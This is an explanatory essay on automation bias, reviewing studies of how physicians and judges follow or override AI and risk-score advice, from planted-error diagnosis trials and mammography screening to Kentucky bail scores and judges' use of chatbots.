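Doctors can often check a program's advice against their own examination of the patient or their own look at the same scan, so they should be able to catch many of its mistakes. In experiments, however, they have followed a good deal of wrong advice and also rejected a good deal of correct advice.

### Planted errors in a diagnosis test

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. For each case, they could read a recommendation from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o, use conventional sources, or do both. Half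 the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other half received the chatbot's recommendations unaltered.

Under the scoring plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians who did not know which advice a participant had received marked the answers.

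| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores runs from about 8 to 20 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

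A wrong recommendation probably did more damage than the average shows, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If each error affected only its own case, the gap in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

However, the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, and sound advice may have raised the other group's scores. Suppose a doctor would score 75% on a case alone, 85% with sound advice and 57% with wrong advice. The gap between the two kinds of advice is 28 points, but wrong advice lowers the score by only 18, and the other 10 come from the benefit of sound advice.

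The trial also can't show whether the training helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that every participant had taken it, so untrained doctors might have done worse still. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of another possible remedy, which the section on human review discusses.

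### Wrong marks and missing marks on mammograms

Radiologists had shown a similar weakness before chatbots reached the clinic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

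| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. As in the Pakistani trial, these gaps reflect both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit of right advice. The radiologists also knew that their ratings would not affect any patient, and Sánchez notes that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

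Those were commission errors, but a program can also cause omission errors by leaving a cancer unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the program missed was 71% without the program and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the program. The study was small and deliberately included many program errors, but its results fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation errors as a problem of attention.

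### Evidence in plain view

Doctors can also see evidence against a machine and fail to learn from it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, July 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians in total. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug not yet proven effective. An AI system had supposedly classified each patient as "highly" or "lowly" sensitive to the drug. The physicians saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 with each label, and decided whether to give each one the drug. After each decision, they immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

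The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, it worked equally well in both groups, and in the second it did not work at all. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
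|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, following the false label would have denied many patients a drug that worked. In the second, the physicians came to believe in both a useless drug and a useless classification.

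These physicians mainly failed by drawing the wrong conclusion from evidence they had been shown, though some may have paid little attention to it. They had no competing task, and each result appeared on the screen right after their decision. When they had to state what they believed about the drug, they still thought it worked better in one group than in the other. A pilot who acts on a false fire alarm, by contrast, may not have looked at the gauges.

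The evidence against the label was fairly strong. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 17 "lowly sensitive" patients, and about 12 of them would have recovered. Suppose only 40% of such patients would have recovered with the drug if the label had been right. Twelve recoveries out of 17 are about 26 times as likely when the true rate is 70% as when it is 40%. By Bayes' rule, a physician who initially thought the label ten times as likely to be right as wrong should have ended up thinking it 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as right. The physicians' response is a more extreme version of the slow revision that Biswas and colleagues measured in their delegation experiment.

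The physicians' choices made the labels look more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other. Anyone who compared only these overall rates would have thought the AI system was right. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups.

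The second experiment did not have that trap, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered whether or not the physicians treated them. But the physicians would still have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and only 8 in the other, again because they had chosen to treat more patients in the first group. Someone who remembered those recoveries but forgot the untreated patients who also recovered would have believed that the drug worked and that the label was accurate.

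The ratings may be high partly because some physicians misread the question. The average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that figure without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. This would explain why they rated a useless drug so highly, but not why they rated it differently for the two groups.

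Vinas and colleagues also consider a more charitable explanation. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these participants knew nothing else about the disease. They may have assumed that someone had already validated the AI system. The researchers reply that this could justify following the labels at first, but the final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. Real doctors may also go along with a program for legal reasons. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that disagreeing with one could make a malpractice suit harder to win.

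The participants were self-reported physicians. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and relied on its professional filter and two questions about their work to screen them. A few may not have been doctors, but it seems unlikely that they produced such a large effect.

### Would a human adviser have done the same?

The experiments by Vinas and colleagues provide no evidence linking the physicians' mistake to a high opinion of machines. In the first experiment, neither general attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of this system significantly predicted how much the labels affected treatment. The team had also run an earlier version with ordinary internet users, without stressing that the classification came from AI, and found the same pattern. This may be because people have trouble abandoning any official-looking label.

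Studies that vary the source of advice reach a similar conclusion. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. A news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or human.

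Regarding a program as another competent colleague may therefore be enough to make doctors follow its wrong advice, even if they don't think machines reason better than people. The same deference can do more harm when the advice comes from a program, because a hospital can give one program to thousands of doctors, while a colleague usually advises far fewer.

### Pathologists and an imperfect program

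The experiments so far used planted errors or invented labels. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI system that made its own mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the system's estimates. They had only ten seconds per image for half of the images in each round.

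These estimates can affect treatment. One genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the share and sends a sample with too few tumour cells, the test can miss a mutation and doctors may choose the wrong drug. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

The experts made 560 estimates with the system's help. In 38 of them (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the system to the wrong side of the threshold. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side. By this measure, the system did slightly more harm than good. Yet it reduced the experts' error on average, for instance from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they were not under time pressure. Many small improvements can reduce the average error without moving an estimate across the threshold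 that matters to the patient.

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the system was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled the experts. But some experts would probably have crossed the threshold by chance when they judged the same image again weeks later. The experiment had no group that did both rounds without the system, so we can't tell these chance changes from the system's influence.

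Such reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, but with so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. Across all the images, the experts gave the system's estimates somewhat more weight when hurried (0.48 against 0.41 in a statistical model), which fits the explanation that they used the system to save effort.

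More experienced participants relied on the system less. The experts also became more confident with its help, and higher confidence in an assisted estimate went with greater reliance on the system. A hospital therefore could not use a pathologist's confidence as a sign that they had checked the system's answer.

Overall, Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the system was right. The experts followed the system's suggestions across the threshold in only 67 of the 560 cases.

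### Too little weight on a good prediction

Radiologists can also lose accuracy by relying too little on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. They varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions, information about the patient's situation, or both. The patient information improved the assessments on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them and their own readings as independent evidence.

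The two mistakes can make the same person rely on a machine too much in one case and too little in another. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on the image raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the AI system has responded to the same shadow, its agreement adds almost no evidence. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%. Counting the prediction at half strength means multiplying by two (the square root of four), which gives 8 to 1, or 89%, and is still too high.

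Now suppose the radiologist sees nothing either way, but the system has detected a subtle pattern that makes the odds of disease 9 to 1, or 90%. The radiologist counts this evidence at half strength, so they multiply the odds by only three and end up at 3 to 1, or 75%. This time they have relied on the system too little, although their habits have not changed.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can also coexist because doctors have trouble telling good advice from bad. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree in 100 cases, and the program is right in 80. If the doctor follows it 70% of the time, regardless of who is right, they will reject 24 correct recommendations and accept 14 wrong ones. If a warning to trust the program less led them to follow it only half the time, they would accept 10 wrong recommendations but reject 40 correct ones. To reduce both errors, the doctor has to get better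 at recognizing when the program is wrong.

Physicians in a chatbot trial also left a large benefit unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through difficult written cases and randomly gave some of them access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

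Sánchez suggests that doctors benefit most when they can easily check a machine's output. In one randomised trial of colonoscopies, doctors found at least one growth in 54.8% of patients when a program pointed out possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it. A doctor can check such a prompt by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis of a complicated illness takes much the same reasoning as making one. No study has tested Sánchez's explanation directly, but it fits both results.

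Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment and described radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence," later made a similar argument with the cardiologist Eric Topol in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

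A clean division of work between doctors and AI has already succeeded in a trial that Sánchez describes. An AI system checked 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, without a specialist reviewing the images on the spot. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. But separating the roles has a drawback where the patient's history matters, because a system that works alone cannot use what only the doctor knows. In the chest X-ray experiment, that information improved the radiologists' assessments.

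### Swedish mammograms with one reader or two

The strongest case for shifting medical work to AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a shortage of these specialists. In one group of the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

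Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. It would have fallen by 50% if every mammogram had gone from two readers to one, so roughly one in eight must still have had two. The system decided which women received a second human opinion, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, gives the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods and counted "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The detection rates in this table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial that Sánchez reports.

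| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The method therefore detected more cancers with no more false alarms and far less work. It also met the trial's main goal of showing that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without. Lund University presents this as 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the true number could be the same or slightly higher.

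The share of cancers detected rose mostly because screening found an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure how often this happened or whether fewer women died. However, the share detected improved for invasive cancers, which can spread, and not for cancers confined to the place where they began, so the extra detections are less likely to have been mainly harmless tumours.

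Some radiologists in the MASAI trial may well have overlooked cancers because the system had not marked them, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did. The trial could not detect these individual lapses, but its totals include any harm they caused. In the vignette studies, by contrast, researchers chose when the machine would be wrong, so they could measure how doctors respond to an error, but not whether patients would be better off with the machine.

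The two kinds of evidence measure different things because the overall effect depends on how often errors occur. The doctor in the earlier example scores 75% alone, 85% with sound advice and 57% with wrong advice. If the program is wrong in half of the cases, as in the flawed group in Pakistan, the doctor averages 71% and would do better without it. If it is wrong in one case out of 20, the doctor averages 83.6% and does better with it, despite being just as easy to mislead.

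MASAI also compared the new method with standard care in Sweden, where two radiologists read each mammogram and still miss some cancers. It followed real patients for two years, in a programme where the radiologists knew their readings would affect patients' care. A hospital that adopts the same method for similar patients has good evidence for delegating, whatever its managers believe about machine rationality.

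That evidence covers one country and one AI system. Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* notes that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so less experienced ones might do worse without a second reader. Updates can also change how a system sorts patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, this update would have halved the share of these cancers that only one radiologist read, but a worse update could have raised that share without anyone noticing.

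Hospitals have adopted other systems with much less testing. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors received these alerts one patient at a time, and they could not have learned from a single alert, however carefully they examined it, how many cases the program was missing.

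## Risk scores and AI in the courts

Courts find it harder than hospitals to tell when a program's advice was wrong, because needless detentions stay hidden. American courts have used such advice for decades. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) reports that Kentucky has scored defendants since at least 1976. It also describes the case of Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set his bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

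### How a score reaches a judge

Kentucky's system from 2011 to 2013 was simple enough to work out by hand. A court employee interviewed each newly arrested person and added up points:

| Points | Facts that add them |
|---|---|
| 7 | A new charge while another case is pending |
| 3 | An earlier conviction for felony escape |
| 2 each | No verified local address for the past year; a warrant or record for missing court; earlier misdemeanour convictions; a history of drug or alcohol abuse |
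| 1 each | No verified means of support; a serious felony charge; missing court on a criminal traffic charge; earlier felony convictions; earlier convictions for violence; current probation or parole for a felony |

A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The employee then telephoned a judge, who heard the risk level but not the points and decided within a few minutes. From June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

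Suppose a defendant has a pending case, one missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse. That makes 13 points, so the law recommends release. If the same person cannot prove they have an income, they have 14 points and get no recommendation.

The points predict misconduct, but people have to choose the cut-off. Before the law, only 32% of defendants received bail without a money condition, while 90% had scores below 14. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature was therefore using the score to make judges more lenient, and could have used it to make them harsher with a different cut-off.

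Other tools vary in how much of their scoring a court can inspect. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which over 40 counties use, adds up points for age and criminal history using a published formula. Albright describes COMPAS, a commercial product, as a black box with hundreds of inputs.

### Why reformers expected objectivity

Two defendants with the same record get the same score, but two judges might treat them differently. The PSA also does not use race or gender. As evidence of accuracy, reformers had an estimate, cited by Albright, that leaving bail decisions to a predictive algorithm could reduce jail populations by 42% without increasing crime. Kentucky's legislators also wanted to reduce the cost of a growing jail population.

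A consistent score can still be unfair, as in the earlier example of the two police districts. Kentucky's checklist also counted poverty directly by adding a point when a defendant had no verified means of support. Black defendants in the state scored 6.4 on average and white defendants 5.3.

### What Kentucky's judges did

The law raised the share of people released without having to post bail by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

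A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) shows that judges often did not follow the recommendation. If they had followed it in every case, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only 4. Release without bail rose more, by 13 points, probably in part because some of the people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

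Albright studied why the law changed judges' decisions. Judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, and the method of calculating it stayed the same, so the recommendation gave them no new information about how risky a defendant was. Decisions to release without money bail still rose by about half for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while decisions about high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, did not change in the same way.

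The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had apparently done in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself, among defendants just below the cut-off. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom judges could recognize as low risk without a program.

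The judges had the same predictions before and after, so a belief that the score was accurate can't easily explain these changes. Albright suggests that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Judges may also have just done what the legislature asked. Neither explanation requires judges to have faith in machines, though the data do not show which one is right.

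Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk were about equally likely to avoid money bail. The recommendation raised that chance by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, and a racial gap opened even between people with identical scores. Most of the gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, rather than because individual judges treated their own Black and white defendants differently.

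If every judge had followed the program's recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk scores were higher. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so in this case the judges' freedom to override the program widened the racial gap.

Kentucky's experience may not be typical. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* found that a large Texas county released more people without cash bail, and detained fewer, after it adopted a risk score. But the study compared people booked just before the change with people booked just after, so it cannot show whether the effect faded as it did in Kentucky.

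### Sentencing in Virginia

A bail judge mainly has to consider whether a defendant will return to court and obey the law in the meantime. A sentencing judge may also consider how much punishment the person deserves, which a risk score does not measure.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But the researchers found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

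Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raised a defendant's risk score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old could accept the prediction completely and still depart from the recommendation. These overrides would count as mistakes if judged only by reoffending.

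### Whether overrides improve decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) evaluated judges' overrides of algorithmic recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation and the facts behind them.

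The researchers compared each judge with the program at the same release rate, because anyone who releases fewer people will see less misconduct. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 80 would be people the judge had jailed, so their outcomes were missing. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released many people others would have detained, and the researchers used the outcomes of those releases to estimate the missing ones.

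On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among people released by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the program, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

The more accurate judges used the program's information in much the same way as the others and overrode the program about as often. They differed in how they used facts the program lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Many of them had worked in law enforcement, compared with far fewer of the more accurate judges.

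These findings depend heavily on the estimates for defendants who stayed in jail. If the researchers had assumed only that they would all have behaved well or all have behaved badly, the share of judges who did worse than the program could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several other estimation methods gave results similar to the main one, which makes the finding more credible. But it covers only one city and a score that the city's pretrial agency had tested on local defendants.

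### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers could compare similar cases in which the judge did or did not see a risk score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that court employees calculated the PSA for every case but showed it to the judge in only some. Judges saw the score in even-numbered cases over 30 months from 2017 to 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

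The PSA's scores led to a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets a defendant go home without paying a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared these recommendations with the judges' decisions in 1,891 cases:

| | The judge did not see the recommendation | The judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
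| The judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| The judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When judges saw the recommendation, they still departed from it in about a quarter of cases. Their decisions also matched it 70% of the time when they had not seen it (left-hand column). The program therefore changed perhaps six decisions in a hundred, though the 75.5% agreement rate alone might suggest that judges were deferring to it. Its influence could be somewhat larger, because the same judges handled both kinds of case and may have learned to guess its recommendations.

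The recommendations did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. A decision counted as a mistake if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, but random assignment makes it possible to tell whether the total changed. Suppose judges give signature bonds to 750 out of 1,000 defendants in each group, and 150 of the 750 misbehave without the score and 130 with it. Both groups should contain the same number of people who would misbehave, so judges who saw the score must have set cash bail for 20 more of them and for 20 fewer people who would have behaved well. That would be 40 fewer mistakes, whereas in Dane County the total barely changed.

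Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the program would have made more mistakes than the judges if it had decided alone, at least for missed court dates and new violent crime. It would have set cash bail for too many people who posed no problem. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges do worse than a program, but they made a different comparison. They held the release rate fixed and tested how well the program ranked defendants, while Ben-Michael's team tested the PSA with its own cut-off, which was stricter than the judges' practice. A program can rank people well and still jail too many of them if its cut-off is too strict. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used the Dane County data to look for a better recommendation rule.

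The result also depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. If 20% of defendants would misbehave, releasing everyone is a mistake in only 20% of cases, so counting all mistakes equally tends to favour leniency. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as a needless cash bail order would not count the two equally.

### Why judges depart from the score

In these studies, courts that bought risk scores did not simply hand their decisions to a machine, but the scores did influence judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell sharply at the point where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Judges gave up some of their authority in some cases, and their reasons for keeping the rest probably differed from place to place.

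Algorithm aversion could explain why the effect faded in Kentucky and Virginia, since people often lose confidence in a program after seeing its mistakes. However, none of these studies gave judges the same recommendation from a human expert. Judges may dislike anyone telling them what to do, as the national security professionals in Logg's experiment seemed to.

Political risk is another possible explanation for the overrides. The public sees only a judge's lenient mistakes, so elected judges such as Kentucky's have a reason to override recommendations of leniency. But in Dane County, about 70% of overrides were more lenient than the program's recommendation, and judges who mainly feared bad headlines should rarely have made such overrides.

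Judges may also have information that the program lacks. This explanation fits the best 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city, though most of the others seem to have overestimated the value of what they knew. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties where judges decide from the charges, a police statement and whatever criminal history they look up, without seeing the defendant. If judges override scores because of what they notice in the courtroom, overrides should be less common in these counties.

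The Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants is the clearest case of judges pursuing their own aims. It also makes over-reliance harder to measure, because whether an override was a mistake depends on what the decision was meant to achieve.

### State v. Loomis

*Judging Risk* notes that American states have generally made these tools advisory and that criminal justice has almost no regulations on their use. The best-known legal limits come from a Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis* (2016).

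Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. He also objected that the score was based on groups rather than on him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account.

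The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, for example when deciding whether someone could safely serve a sentence in the community. But judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also explain which other factors support the sentence.

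The court also required a written warning in any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. The warning must say that:

- the company does not disclose how it calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
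- the corrections department was its intended user, for decisions after sentencing.

A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* expressed doubt that this warning would make judges more sceptical. The warning does not indicate how serious the criticisms are, and judges cannot know how much to discount a score without knowing how the program produced it. Judges are also under pressure to use the tools. No experiment has settled whether the warning works, but the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference to the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

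The requirement to give independent reasons has a similar weakness, because a judge can sincerely write down other reasons after the score has influenced the decision. The analysts in Anthropic's trial did this when they justified choices that an AI agent had steered. However, judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County often departed from scores without such a warning, so judges may defer blindly less often than the warning implies.

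### Judges and language models

A risk score gives a judge one piece of information, which the judge can reject in a few words, whereas a language model can find the cases, summarise the evidence and write the order. Rejecting a finished draft means doing the work again, so studies of risk scores may be of little use in predicting how judges will treat language models.

Some judges have used these models openly. In 2024 the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" in an insurance policy. He included the question and the answers in a separate opinion, where readers could see and dispute them. He also suggested that such models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of words.

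Other uses came to light only because something went wrong. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained invented quotations or other serious errors. In letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. In both cases the judge delegated work to staff, and it was the staff who chose to pass some of it to AI.

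Lawyers can also introduce invented citations into court orders. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce order because it relied on cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it. Courts were signing lawyers' drafts long before chatbots existed, but chatbots make it easier to produce a false draft that looks well researched.

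Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The system evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. The parties must agree to use the system, whereas a criminal defendant usually cannot refuse a risk score. Consent was the issue in 2025 when John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write the decision.

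Experiments suggest that different factors influence the decisions of models and judges. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether precedent favoured the defendant. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions more than precedent did, while precedent had more influence on GPT-4o's.

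This fits the popular picture of a rational machine, but whether it makes the model a better judge depends on whether one thinks judges should simply apply the law as written or leave room for mercy. Following precedent is also a different skill from predicting behaviour. When Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model on the Dane County bail cases, it made more mistakes than the judges. Newer models may predict better, but even a model that reasoned perfectly would lack facts that are not in the file.

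Courts have begun to write rules for these tools. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, allows judges and staff to use AI but warns them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. It also advises them to verify AI output. California required every state court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025. That rule covers court staff and judges' administrative work, while a non-binding standard covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases. Guidance for judges in England and Wales holds them personally responsible for anything issued in their name and advises against using chatbots for legal research.

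All of these rules leave the decision with a human judge, and none sets a minimum time for checking a draft. A court could test how well its judges check drafts by comparing similar cases with and without the tool, as researchers did in Dane County. It could also plant a false citation in some practice drafts and count how many judges notice.

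## Why public bodies treat machine output as objective

Judges can reject a risk score in a few words because the law gives them the authority to decide. Many other officials have less authority of their own. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that such officials adopt numerical rules largely because the rules look impersonal.

### Numbers for officials whom outsiders distrust

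Porter thought that numbers gained their prestige in government mainly through pressure from outside, whereas the usual explanation is that they worked so well in natural science that people applied them to society too. He described quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Officials from a secure elite can ask others to accept their judgement, but officials whom outsiders suspect of favouritism need a method that seems to leave them no choice.

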